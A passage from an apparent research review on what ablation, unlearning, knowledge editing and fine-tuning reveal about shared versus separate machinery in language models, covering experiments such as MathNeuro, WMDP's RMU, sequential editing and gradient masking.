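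*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of collapse from a specific language deficit. The researchers trained a classifier to tell text resembling aphasia from machine noise such as endless repetition, and used it to choose which attention heads to disable. In 38 of 42 settings, the models produced text resembling the intended type of aphasia, and in the other four they produced noise. The same classifier guided the search and judged the results, but human experts agreed with 90% of its labels. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably, so even these specific deficits didn't come from separate parts of the model.

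*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) compared models' activations on sentences and on lists of non-words, then zeroed the 1% of units with the largest difference in favour of sentences. Performance on language tests fell sharply. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the damaged Mistral-7B produced little more than the word "fool" over and over. A model in that state couldn't answer a mathematics question either, so the language tests alone don't show that the units serve only language.

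Hanna and colleagues suggest that the method may have selected outliers, neurons with activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Disturbing these neurons can ruin a model's performance whatever the task. Outliers explain Qin and colleagues' result less convincingly, because zeroing the 1,000 neurons with the largest activations did much less harm than zeroing the few neurons they identified as critical.

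### Removing mathematics with and without the shared parameters

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, used a measure of importance that doesn't depend on two versions of a problem. It multiplies the absolute size of each weight by the size of the activations that pass through it:

importance = |weight| × size of incoming activations

A weight that is equally active in every mathematics problem can therefore score highly. Christ and colleagues used school mathematics problems to apply the measure to five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then set the most important weights to zero. The models lost their ability to do mathematics and to answer questions on reading comprehension and general knowledge. Mathematics scores fell equally far whether they removed 0.01% or 15% of the weights, which suggests that a few essential weights may have caused much of the damage,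 as in Qin and colleagues' experiment.

The MathNeuro method removes only weights that are important for mathematics but not for a second task. Mathematics scores still collapsed, but reading and knowledge scores fell only about as much as they did after removing the same number of weights at random. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the top 15% of weights for mathematics overlapped so much with the top 15% for the other task that the weights important only for mathematics made up less than 2% of all parameters.

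MathNeuro spares the shared weights by design, so its selective result shows only that mathematics needs some weights that the other tasks can largely do without. The large overlap suggests that the tasks also rely on many of the same weights, but weights with large activations probably score highly on almost any text, whether or not the task needs them.

Another problem is that the mathematics questions required the model to write out a chain of reasoning, while the reading and knowledge questions only required it to choose an option. An ablation that impaired the model's ability to write long answers could therefore look like one that impaired its mathematics. Christ and colleagues partly answer this concern by testing the damaged models on eight new tasks. Performance collapsed on the three mathematical ones, including the multiple-choice MathQA, and mostly held up on the other five.

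The MathNeuro paper also tested strengthening the mathematical weights, multiplying them by 1.1 in most models and by 1.01 in the largest. Scores on the school mathematics problems rose by 4% to 17%, with no meaningful loss in reading or knowledge. This improvement is useful evidence because random changes are much more likely to harm a network than to help it. However, strengthening random weights also helped some models, so the gains aren't entirely specific to the weights MathNeuro selects.

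### Double dissociation without modules

If damage harms social reasoning but spares grammar, social reasoning may just be more fragile. To rule this out, psychologists look for a double dissociation, in which different damage has the opposite effect, harming grammar but sparing social reasoning. Fragility alone is a poor explanation for both results.

Han and colleagues illustrate a double dissociation with a question about how heat changes a rubber band. After they zeroed the neurons most important for language, the model still got the physics right, but its grammar was poor. After they zeroed the neurons most important for physical reasoning, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This is only one question, but the average losses across tasks show the same pattern.

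A double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has a separate module for each ability. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites Plaut and Shallice (1993), who showed that graded damage can cause opposite deficits in a network without separate modules. Plaut (1995) developed the argument with a network that had learned to connect written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired performance on abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse, although neither set was devoted to one kind of word.

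Jonas and Kording (2017) made a similar point with a simulated microprocessor that ran three video games. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game and left the others running. Each of these transistors performed a simple operation that the other games happened not to depend on in the same way, and none was dedicated to the game that stopped.

One reply is that the dissociations did reveal differences between parts. Plaut's two sets of connections had different functions, but it would be a mistake to label those functions "abstract words" and "concrete words". On this view, a double dissociation is good evidence that two tasks depend on different parts to different degrees, but poor evidence about what those parts do.

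Han and colleagues' design also reduces the risk that their results are accidental. They selected neurons on one task and tested them on others, and the pattern was similar in six models. A neuron that only one task happens to need wouldn't reliably matter for other tasks of the same type. It is still uncertain whether the neurons are labeled correctly, though. Seven of the nine physical tasks show the model two solved examples, then ask it to choose between two opposite outcomes, such as "floats" and "sinks". The neurons the physical tasks share might support that kind of choice as much as an understanding of physics.

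### Why the severity of damage must match

A double dissociation can even result from a single kind of damage in different amounts. Suppose test A is unaffected until damage passes a threshold, while test B declines steadily. The losses in points might be:

| General damage | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 10 |
| Severe | 60 | 40 |

Mild damage harms B more than A, and severe damage does the reverse, although both interventions affect the same parts of the model. A researcher who didn't know that one intervention was more severe could easily conclude that A and B depend on different parts. To avoid this error, researchers need to compare interventions that do equal overall harm.

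Roll and colleagues zeroed weights in the attention or feed-forward layers of five models with about 1 billion parameters each, then had another language model check the output for symptoms of aphasia. At least one symptom appeared in 57% of responses after attention damage and 59% after feed-forward damage. Among cases with similar total numbers of symptoms, the two kinds of damage still produced different mixtures of symptoms. Feed-forward damage more often made the meaning unclear, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the sound structure of words. The differences were small, typically a couple of percentage points for each symptom.

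Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied Wasserstein neurons, whose activations have a distribution far from the usual bell curve and which respond very differently to similar inputs. In each layer, they set only the negative values to zero in the 1% of neurons that best fit this description. For a control of similar severity, they did the same to the neurons that fit it least, adding more until perplexity rose by about the same amount. This took 20% to 50% of the neurons in each layer, depending on the model.

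The table shows the resulting change in percentage points on TSE and the average change across eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. TSE is a grammar test in which models choose between a correct and an incorrect sentence.

| Model | Disabled neurons | Grammar (TSE) | Eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wasserstein | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Matched control | +1.5 | −10.6 |
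| Mistral 7B | Wasserstein | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Matched control | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Wasserstein | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Matched control | −2.4 | −1.7 |

Llama and Mistral show a clear double dissociation, and differences in overall severity can't easily explain it. In Qwen, ablating the Wasserstein neurons hurt grammar more than the control did, but the two interventions did about equal harm elsewhere. Scores on four of the eight other benchmarks fell further after the Wasserstein ablation, and scores on the other four fell further after the control.

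Matching on perplexity has a limitation, because perplexity depends partly on grammar. In Llama, the Wasserstein ablation mainly made punctuation and words such as "the" and auxiliary verbs harder to predict. A control that doesn't affect those tokens must do more harm to others to reach the same perplexity. Matching therefore creates some trade-off between grammar and everything else, but doesn't determine its size.

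The damage was also uneven within grammar. Llama fell from 84% to 55% on TSE, where guessing gives 50%, but only from 81% to 78% on BLiMP, a broader grammar test with 67 parts. The Wasserstein neurons therefore seem to matter much more for some constructions than for others, so this ablation may remove something narrower than grammar.

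## What else is damaged when a model is made to forget, edited or fine-tuned?

Unlearning, editing and fine-tuning nearly always weaken some capabilities they weren't aimed at, and the damage often depends more on the method than on the target. One editing method lowered a model's score on a general exam from 70% to 9% within 100 edits, while another left it at 65% after 500. These interventions can change weights across many layers, so a loss in another capability isn't necessarily caused by the loss of the targeted one.

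### How gradient ascent and RMU make a model forget

Gradient ascent reverses the step that ordinary training takes:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on the forget set

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text, and the gradient is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Ordinary training changes a word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the word's probability, so the changes shrink as *p* approaches 1. Under gradient ascent, *p* approaches 0 and the changes stay near full size. Further steps after the knowledge is gone therefore keep changing weights that the model uses for other texts.

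Researchers therefore often add terms to the training objective that limit other changes to the model. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) describes an objective that combines the forgetting term with ordinary training on a retain set and a penalty for changing the model's predicted probabilities on that set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations instead of predictions. As defined in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), it pushes the activations on forget texts towards a meaningless pattern. With the usual retain term, the loss is

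$$\lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{forget}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{retain}) - h_{\text{old}}(\text{retain}) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed during training, $c$ sets the size of the pattern and $\alpha$ sets the importance of the retain texts.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method, along with a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. An early version, called CUT, pushed a model's activations from those of an "expert" towards those of a "novice". It lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in many subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

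The average MMLU score fell only slightly, but scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so little in the training distinguished harmless virology from hazardous virology.

Some of this loss may come from vocabulary. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single token from the forget set can make a model misbehave on an otherwise unrelated question. A virology question is likely to contain such tokens, so a model might fail it even if the relevant knowledge is intact.

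### How far does forgetting spread?

Su and colleagues measured the spread of damage by changing only the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each set separately, using three methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The methods were gradient ascent; NPO, whose updates weaken as the model moves away from its original predictions; and UNDIAL, which trains the model on a copy of its own predictions with the unwanted words made less likely.

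After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 times on passages about other topics. The order was the same for every combination of model and method, but the size of the increases differed greatly. On the forget set, the ratio reached 12.85 for gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B and stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 for NPO and UNDIAL. The increases differed partly because Su and colleagues ran gradient ascent without a retain term.

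To compare damage after different amounts of forgetting, they used a ratio:

damage ratio = rise in log perplexity on other text / rise in log perplexity on the forget set

A ratio of 0 means the model forgot only the target text, and 1 means both texts were damaged equally. The averages for Llama under gradient ascent correspond to ratios of about 0.8 for passages on the same topic and 0.5 for passages on other topics. Passages on other topics were therefore damaged about half as much as those the model was supposed to forget.

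The loss of usable knowledge was smaller. Su and colleagues tested the same Llama models on multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.1% on the forget set, from 57.9% to 54.3% on the same topic and from 59.0% to 56.2% on other topics. Perplexity on other topics had more than doubled, but accuracy fell by only about 3 points. The models got worse at predicting the exact wording of these passages but could still answer most of the questions they could answer before. The difference between the same topic and other topics also nearly disappeared, with accuracy falling by 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics.

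Su and colleagues tested whether researchers can predict the damage before they unlearn anything. They calculated 80 measurements of the texts, such as length and variety, and trained three statistical models to predict the damage ratio from them. On a topic held back from training, the best model explained between 58% and 89% of the variance, depending on the language model and unlearning method. These figures are slightly inflated because the best model was chosen by its results on that same test.

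The strongest predictor of damage was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the other text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The closer the two sets were, the greater the damage. Longer forget texts also did more damage. The embeddings came from a small separate model, so they contain no information about which neurons Llama or Qwen uses.

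Distance alone was not enough to predict the damage. For Llama, predictions based on distance and related measures had rank correlations with the actual damage of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. Using all 80 measurements raised the correlations to 0.54 for gradient ascent and 0.56 for NPO, but UNDIAL's barely changed, at 0.59. However, Su and colleagues elsewhere report correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both language models, apparently from the same kind of test, so the strength of the effect is less clear than its direction.

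### What happens after a thousand edits?

Suppose a model knows that a company has its headquarters in Boston, and researchers want it to answer Denver. In many editing methods, the target is a weight matrix $W$ in a feed-forward layer, which turns an input pattern $k$, representing the company, into an output pattern $Wk$ that helps produce the answer. The researchers record $k$, search for an output $v^*$ that makes the model answer Denver, and change the matrix so that $k$ leads to $v^*$. The smallest change that achieves this is

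$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The same change alters the output for any other input $k'$ that overlaps with $k$:

$$\Delta W k' = (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k \cdot k'}{k \cdot k}$$

If the fraction is 0.1, the other input receives a tenth of the edit. That may be harmless once, but if 1,000 edits of similar size each add a tenth in unrelated directions, the total change is typically about 0.1 × √1,000, or three times the size of a whole edit. Many edits can therefore damage a fact unrelated to any of them.

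Practical editing methods are designed to limit this damage. MEMIT spreads its changes over several matrices and uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce their effect on how the model processes common inputs. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that a sample of existing knowledge doesn't use.

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested these methods by making 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B. Anand also tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a network, and compared the results with those of random changes to the weights. Besides MMLU, Anand measured how well the model judged evidence about unedited facts by having it choose between its remembered answer and a conflicting one in a document. The last column shows the increase in the model's error rate, averaged as it answers more and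 more questions, starting with those it is most confident about.

| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Increase in error when judging evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random, matched in size | 62.5 | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.5 | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5 | 30.7 | 0.164 |
| Random, severe | 37.25 | 26.0 | 0.088 |

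Cautious LoRA left MMLU unchanged but made the model much less accurate about when to rely on a document. A random change that lowered MMLU by 25 points harmed this ability slightly less. The edits therefore caused specific damage that general decline doesn't explain, and testing only MMLU would have missed it. All the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests about 400 questions, so small differences such as the 2-point loss after MEMIT could be due to chance.

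The collapse after AlphaEdit depended on details that had little to do with the edited facts. Making the same 1,000 edits in two other orders gave MMLU scores of 24.5% and 51.75%. Larger batches, which require fewer successive changes to the weights, left the score at 57.5%. MEMIT barely affected Qwen's MMLU score but reduced Mistral-7B's to 24.25%, about what guessing would give. In all these runs, the edits appeared to succeed completely.

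Results for longer passages of text vary just as much. *ManiEdit* (2026) compares its own method with three others on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Within 100 edits, two of the three, RECT and AnyEdit, lowered the model's MMLU score from 70.4% to 9.3% and 9.5%, respectively. Both also lowered its scores to zero on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Since guessing on MMLU would give 25%, the edited models had probably stopped giving usable answers, as Qin and colleagues' models did after ablation. After 500 edits with the ManiEdit method, the MMLU score was still 64.9%.

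In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), repeatedly editing medical facts with ROME or the newer MEMIT lowered scores on both medical and non-medical MMLU subjects, while scores stayed fairly stable with AlphaEdit. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that thousands of simultaneous edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit impaired mathematics, sentiment analysis and inference together. This joint decline can be avoided, since the method in *EngramEdit* (2026), which changes only the embeddings of selected short word sequences, kept over 96% of the average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits.

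Researchers who introduce an editing method have an incentive to choose tests that suit it, so the exact rankings should be read with some caution. But if changing a set of facts necessarily damaged a model's mathematics and reading skills, every successful editing method would cause that damage. The wide gaps between methods suggest that much of the broad decline comes from how the methods change the weights.

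### A damage matrix with 85 rows

Fine-tuning also damages some capabilities far more than others. When Jin and Ren fine-tuned an instruction-following version of OLMo-7B on four new tasks, its average score on a test of following instructions fell from 39.9 to 21.0. On MMLU-Pro it fell only from 18.2 to 17.2, and on graduate-level science questions it rose from 26.4 to 28.0.

Their larger experiment, from 2024, produced the damage matrix of 85 fine-tuning tasks by 141,876 training documents. The tasks included summarising, paraphrasing and answering questions, and each entry is the rise in OLMo-7B's log perplexity on one document after one task. Jin and Ren then asked how simple a formula could reproduce the 12 million entries. The simplest, a rank-1 approximation, gives one number to each task and one to each document:

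damage ≈ harmfulness of the task × fragility of the document

The rank-1 approximation has the same form as the one-factor equation for benchmark scores, but its rows are copies of one model fine-tuned on different tasks rather than separately developed models. A rank-3 approximation adds two more products of the same kind, so it can account for particular tasks doing extra harm to the model's performance on particular documents.

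In the OLMo models, a rank-1 approximation explained more than 50% of the variance, and a rank-3 approximation explained more than 69%. The additional components were hard to interpret. In one of the clearer patterns, performance on documents from Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site, fell less after training on summarising tasks and more after training on certain paraphrasing tasks.

Jin and Ren also tested whether the formula could predict damage from a new task. They measured the damage to 30 documents and used the pattern from earlier tasks to predict the damage to the rest. For OLMo-7B, the typical error on the paper's scale was 7.40 when harmfulness and fragility were added, 7.31 when they were multiplied (rank 1) and 7.14 with rank 5, so components beyond the first improved the predictions only slightly. More complex patterns helped more in an older model, MPT-7B, where the typical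 error was 13.33 with the additive formula and 10.41 with a factorisation like the rank-5 one.

Newer model families fit the simple formula less well. In a comparison that used 19 tasks for every family, a rank-3 approximation explained over 88% of the variance in Pythia and MPT, about 75% in OLMo-7B and about 65% in OLMo2. Jin and Ren conclude that forgetting is more complicated in more capable models. The poorer fit may instead be due to the newer models forgetting less, because chance variation makes up more of the matrix when the real losses are small. Families that forgot more generally had a better fit. Jin and Ren collected the data in a single run, so it is difficult to estimate how much of the variation was chance.

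In OLMo-1B, a document's similarity to the new task barely predicted how much it was damaged. Jin and Ren found a correlation of −0.05 when they compared words and 0.02 when they compared the model's internal representations. Two measures based on gradients, which estimate how learning the task should affect a document, did no better, with correlations of 0.06 and almost exactly zero.

This seems to contradict Su and colleagues, who found that distance between texts was the best predictor of damage, but differences between the two experiments may explain why. Su and colleagues divided the damage by the amount of forgetting, which removes much of the difference between strong and weak interventions. Jin and Ren correlated similarity with raw damage, so differences in intervention strength and in the fragility of documents can hide a smaller effect of similarity. Unlearning also targets the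 content of passages directly, while fine-tuning on summaries or multiple-choice questions may mainly change a model's writing style and format.

### Why a rank-1 fit is not a general factor

A good rank-1 fit can arise even if nothing inside the model serves more than one kind of document. Suppose three fine-tuning tasks cause weight changes of size 1, 2 and 4, and three documents have fragilities of 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying the sizes by the fragilities gives these losses:

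| | News story (fragility 1) | Forum post (fragility 2) | Computer code (fragility 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task X (size 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Task Y (size 2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Task Z (size 4) | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The formula explains 100% of the variance, but we can't tell from the table whether the three kinds of document depend on a shared part of the model. The model could use separate neurons for news, forum posts and code and still produce these numbers, as long as each task disturbs all three sets and Task Z disturbs them four times as much as Task X. Code might then be more fragile simply because one wrong symbol matters more there. A single shared part could produce the same table if the tasks damaged it by 1, 2 and 4 units and the documents depended on it to different degrees.

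A rank-1 approximation can fit well even when some of the damage is specific. If Task X's loss on the news story is 5 instead of 1, Task X harms news more than code, while Task Z does the opposite. That is a double dissociation, yet the best rank-1 approximation still explains about 84% of the variance, because the large losses from Task Z dominate the table. Researchers can make such exceptions visible by dividing each row by its total. Every row of the original table then becomes 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and any row that departs from this pattern shows a task with a more specific effect.

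Su and colleagues' later experiment also produced a damage matrix, with 100 forget sets and 100 evaluation sets. Some topics caused broader damage when the model unlearned them, and some were more vulnerable whatever it unlearned, as differences in harmfulness and fragility would imply. But the damage was consistently greatest when the forget set and the evaluation set came from the same topic. A rank-1 table can't reproduce this pattern, so at least some of the damage was specific to the subject.

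### Fat-handed interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes theories, by James Woodward and others, in which a cause is something one could use to change its effect. Roughly, if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. An experiment that changes C in the wrong way might also change E, but it wouldn't show that C is the cause.

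An intervention is fat-handed if it also affects the outcome through routes that bypass its target. The philosopher Kevin Kelly came up with the name, according to Scheines (2005) in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*. It evokes a chess player who reaches for one piece and knocks over others. Machine-learning researchers sometimes use the term more broadly. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) applies it to any intervention with more than one target variable.

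For a language model, let the target be the parts of the network that capability A uses, and let B be another capability. The damage to B then has two sources:

total loss in B = loss through the target + loss that reaches B directly

If losses through the target are proportional to the loss in A, this becomes

$$\Delta_B = b\,\Delta_A + d$$

where $b$ is the number of points B loses for each point A loses and $d$ is the direct damage. Suppose A is biology and B is medicine, and unlearning lowers them by 30 and 12 points. With $b = 0.4$ and $d = 0$, all of medicine's loss comes from parts it shares with biology. With $b = 0$ and $d = 12$, the two subjects share nothing and the intervention simply damaged medicine as well. One experiment gives one equation with two unknowns, so it can't tell these cases apart.

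Scheines distinguishes two kinds of fat-handed intervention. The first affects the outcome through a variable other than its target, and researchers can correct for this if they measure that variable. For instance, if unlearning makes a model less fluent, they can compare damaged models that are equally fluent. The second changes the outcome directly, which Scheines calls fatal to causal inference. An example would be an edit that disturbs the separate weights used for medicine, because no intermediate measurement separates this harm from the harm caused through the target.

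### Which controls separate the two kinds of damage?

Random weight changes of equal size show how much harm a change does just by being large. Anand matched the size of random changes to those of an editing method in each layer, and the random changes had almost no effect. But most random directions matter little to a network's output, so an edit can easily do more harm than a random change of the same size. Anand therefore also made larger random changes that lowered MMLU at least as much as editing did. If unlearning A lowers B only as much as random changes that do equal overall harm, the drop in B is weak evidence that A and B share parts.

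Another useful control is to stop each method at the same biology score, so that the amount of forgetting matches. Suppose a second method also lowers biology by 30 points but lowers medicine by 25 instead of 12. If forgetting biology lowers medicine equally under both methods, the extra 13 points must be direct damage. At most 12 points could then have come from forgetting biology, provided neither method improved medicine in some other way. Su and colleagues' damage ratio is a rougher substitute because it relies on losses on the two texts growing in proportion.

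Exact matching is often unavailable, but several methods aimed at one target can still be informative. *The WMDP Benchmark* gives these percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |

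CUT lowered the model's hazardous biology score by 36.2 points and its MMLU score by 1.5, so by this measure $b$ is at most about 0.04. LLMU lowered the biology score by only 6 points, which at that rate should lower MMLU by about a quarter of a point, but MMLU fell by 13.3 points. LLMU also reduced the model's score in a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.00, so most of the MMLU loss probably comes from general disruption.

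This estimate assumes that the methods damage biology in the same way and that CUT didn't offset some of its own damage to MMLU scores. Both assumptions could be wrong, since one method may erase knowledge while another only blocks access to it, and CUT's retain term might compensate for some losses. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that LLMU and SSD damaged more than their target, but weaker evidence that hazardous biology contributes almost nothing to MMLU.

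Brief retraining can help distinguish erased knowledge from blocked knowledge. If unlearning A also damages B, researchers can briefly train the model on text that teaches neither. If B quickly recovers, the weights that store it were probably still intact, and the loss came from something like disrupted activations or a broken answer format. *The WMDP Benchmark* raises the possibility that RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it, because the method changes only three layers. However, simple classifiers trained on the activations of models unlearned with CUT could answer the hazardous questions only slightly better than chance.

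Even a few passages about medicine in the retraining text could teach the model medicine again. Researchers can check for this by giving the same training to an undamaged copy and, ideally, to a model that never learned B. A loss that remains after retraining still doesn't prove that A and B share parts, since direct damage to B's own weights can last just as long.

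## Does joint damage show shared machinery or only related training?

Joint damage can come from shared machinery, and much of it apparently did in the most direct experiment. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same articles but kept biology more separate from other knowledge in some of them. When biology was removed with two of the three unlearning methods, the models with the most separation lost only about a quarter as much general knowledge as the ordinary model. Other experiments show that training data strongly influence which capabilities rise and fall together, so either shared machinery or related training could explain a joint loss in an ordinary model.

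### What each hypothesis predicts

Sometimes an intervention that targets capability A also weakens capability B. According to the shared-substrate hypothesis, this happens because A and B use some of the same parts of the network. If so, the joint damage should be smaller in a network where A and B share fewer parts, even if the network learned both from the same text.

Under the exposure-only hypothesis, A and B share no important parts. Their scores correlate across models because developers collect related text together, and B declines because the forget set for A contains some of B's content. Removing that content from the forget set should end the joint damage, while reorganising the network should make no difference.

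In the equation for fat-handed interventions, $\Delta_B = b\,\Delta_A + d$, $b$ is zero under the exposure-only hypothesis, leaving only the direct damage $d$, and positive under the shared-substrate hypothesis. Training on related data can also lead a network to share parts, so evidence that exposure matters doesn't count against sharing.

"Parts" need not mean whole neurons. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* analyses unlearning in linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of an example's features. As with an edit to a weight matrix, gradient ascent on one example changes the prediction for another in proportion to the overlap between their features. All predictions use the same weights, but only those for examples similar to the forgotten one change much. So damage concentrated on similar material does not prove that a model stores that material in a separate place. Two capabilities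 in a language model could use the same neurons but different patterns of activity across them, and so have little relevant machinery in common.

### Training a separate place for biology

Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking to vary how much machinery biology shares with other knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had developed the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* to remove dangerous knowledge. All six models had 254 million parameters and were trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of them from biology articles. In each of the 16 layers, Wybitul's team set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology.

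In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, the training procedure calculates how each weight should change to improve the prediction, and all the weights change. Masking alters this according to the article:

- With a biology article, the whole network makes the prediction, but the procedure then cancels every change outside the biology part. Only the biology part learns from the article.
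- With a random 10% of the other articles, the procedure switches off the biology part before the prediction. The rest of the network has to manage without it, and the biology part stays as it was.
- With the remaining 90% of the other articles, training is ordinary and any weight can change.

Shilov and colleagues found that the separation tends to reinforce itself, so the biology in the last group's articles about medicine or farming need not undo it. In models trained on English and Spanish children's stories, Spanish text mainly changed the weights set aside for Spanish, even without masking. In one test, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unmasked during training. After they deleted those weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens.

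Wybitul and colleagues used masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they left the biology part in place afterwards. They averaged each model's final-layer activations over each article and measured how far the biology articles lay from the others. By all three measures they used, more masking produced more separation. Most of the increase came between 40% and 60%, so the models are closer to two groups than to a smooth series.

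### Unlearning biology in the six models

The researchers made the models unlearn biology using gradient ascent, RMU and weight divergence, which pushes the weights away from their original values. They compared the models at the point where loss on biology articles had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5, so that each had forgotten the same amount. The table compares the ordinary model with the most separate models. The related subjects are medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which none of the methods used for training.

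| Method | Harm to general articles in the ordinary model | Harm to related subjects in the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | About 4 times as great | About 4 times as great |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times as great | Greater, but within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times as great | No clear difference |

The result for gradient ascent is clearest because the models fall into the same two groups as in the separation measurements. Under weight divergence, the margins of error also overlap for general articles. RMU did about a hundredth as much harm as weight divergence, so its fourfold ratio compares two very small losses. Under RMU, the model with 20% masking also did as well as the most separate models.

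The exposure-only hypothesis can't easily explain these differences, because all six models were trained on the same articles, and the forget set and unlearning methods were the same too. If some biology articles contain history, unlearning them directly damages knowledge of history in every model, which could account for the losses that remain in the most separate models. But if this damage is equally large in the ordinary model, it accounts for at most a quarter of that model's loss under gradient ascent. At least three quarters would then depend on how knowledge is organised in the network.

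That calculation assumes that masking changed nothing else that matters, which Wybitul and colleagues don't claim. Masking concentrates biology in a few weights as well as separating it from other subjects, and concentration alone might make biology easier to unlearn cleanly. Masking also slowed learning in Shilov and colleagues' models, by the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute. The evidence comes from small models and a single subject, and it covers text prediction, not benchmark scores. There was only one model at each level of masking. The margins of error come from repeating the unlearning five times, so they don't show how much two models with the same amount of masking would differ.

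### Similar scores, different organisation

A larger experiment also kept the data fixed and varied the organisation. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models with the same architecture and 14 billion parameters each on the same trillion tokens. Every feed-forward layer in these models consists of 128 small networks called experts, and only eight of them are used for each token. The standard model could use any experts for any token. The EMO model was restricted to a limited pool of experts for each document, which encourages it to use the same experts for documents on similar subjects.

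EMO and the standard model had similar benchmark scores, with 42.8% and 42.4% on MMLU and 12.0% and 13.9% on school mathematics. For each subject, the researchers then kept the quarter of the experts that each model used most and removed the rest. EMO's average score across subjects fell by about 1 point and the standard model's by more than 10. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore respond very differently to damage, which is a strong reason not to infer a network's organisation from its scores.

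The test shows that EMO can still handle a subject after most of its experts are removed. It doesn't show that removing the mathematics experts would leave performance on history intact, because the two subjects could share some experts. Both models also use their attention layers and one expert per layer for every subject.

### Identical training without shared knowledge

Related training data don't guarantee shared parts. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, demonstrated this with two copies of English. They gave each word two token numbers, one per copy, so that a model started training with no information linking the two. They also added invented facts to the training text, such as what a fictional company sells, and varied how often each fact appeared in each copy.

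Their score measures how much a fact read in one copy helps the model answer questions in the other. At 100%, it helps as much as a fact read in the same copy, and at 0% it doesn't help at all. Small negative scores are due to chance. The researchers varied the data and the starting values of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

| | Different articles in the two copies | Same articles in both copies |
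|---|---|---|
| Unrelated embeddings at the start | −2.6% | −0.1% |
| Matching embeddings at the start | 78.6% | 84.6% |

Making the articles identical barely changed the score, while matching the embeddings raised it by about 80 points. In another test, the researchers kept part of the two embeddings in each pair identical throughout training. Sharing 20% of each embedding gave a score of 8.6%, and sharing 50% gave 82.7%.

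With unrelated embeddings, the model learned the two copies equally well but separately. If researchers trained many such models with different budgets, scores in the two copies would rise together almost perfectly, even though the models couldn't use a fact learned in one copy in the other. This is the outside-cause structure, in which separate abilities correlate because the same conditions shaped both.

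The experiment tests learning rather than damage. It covers only factual knowledge, so the two copies might still share machinery for grammar or reasoning. But an ordinary English–Arabic model scored only 0.9%, so the separation isn't just a product of the artificial setup.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

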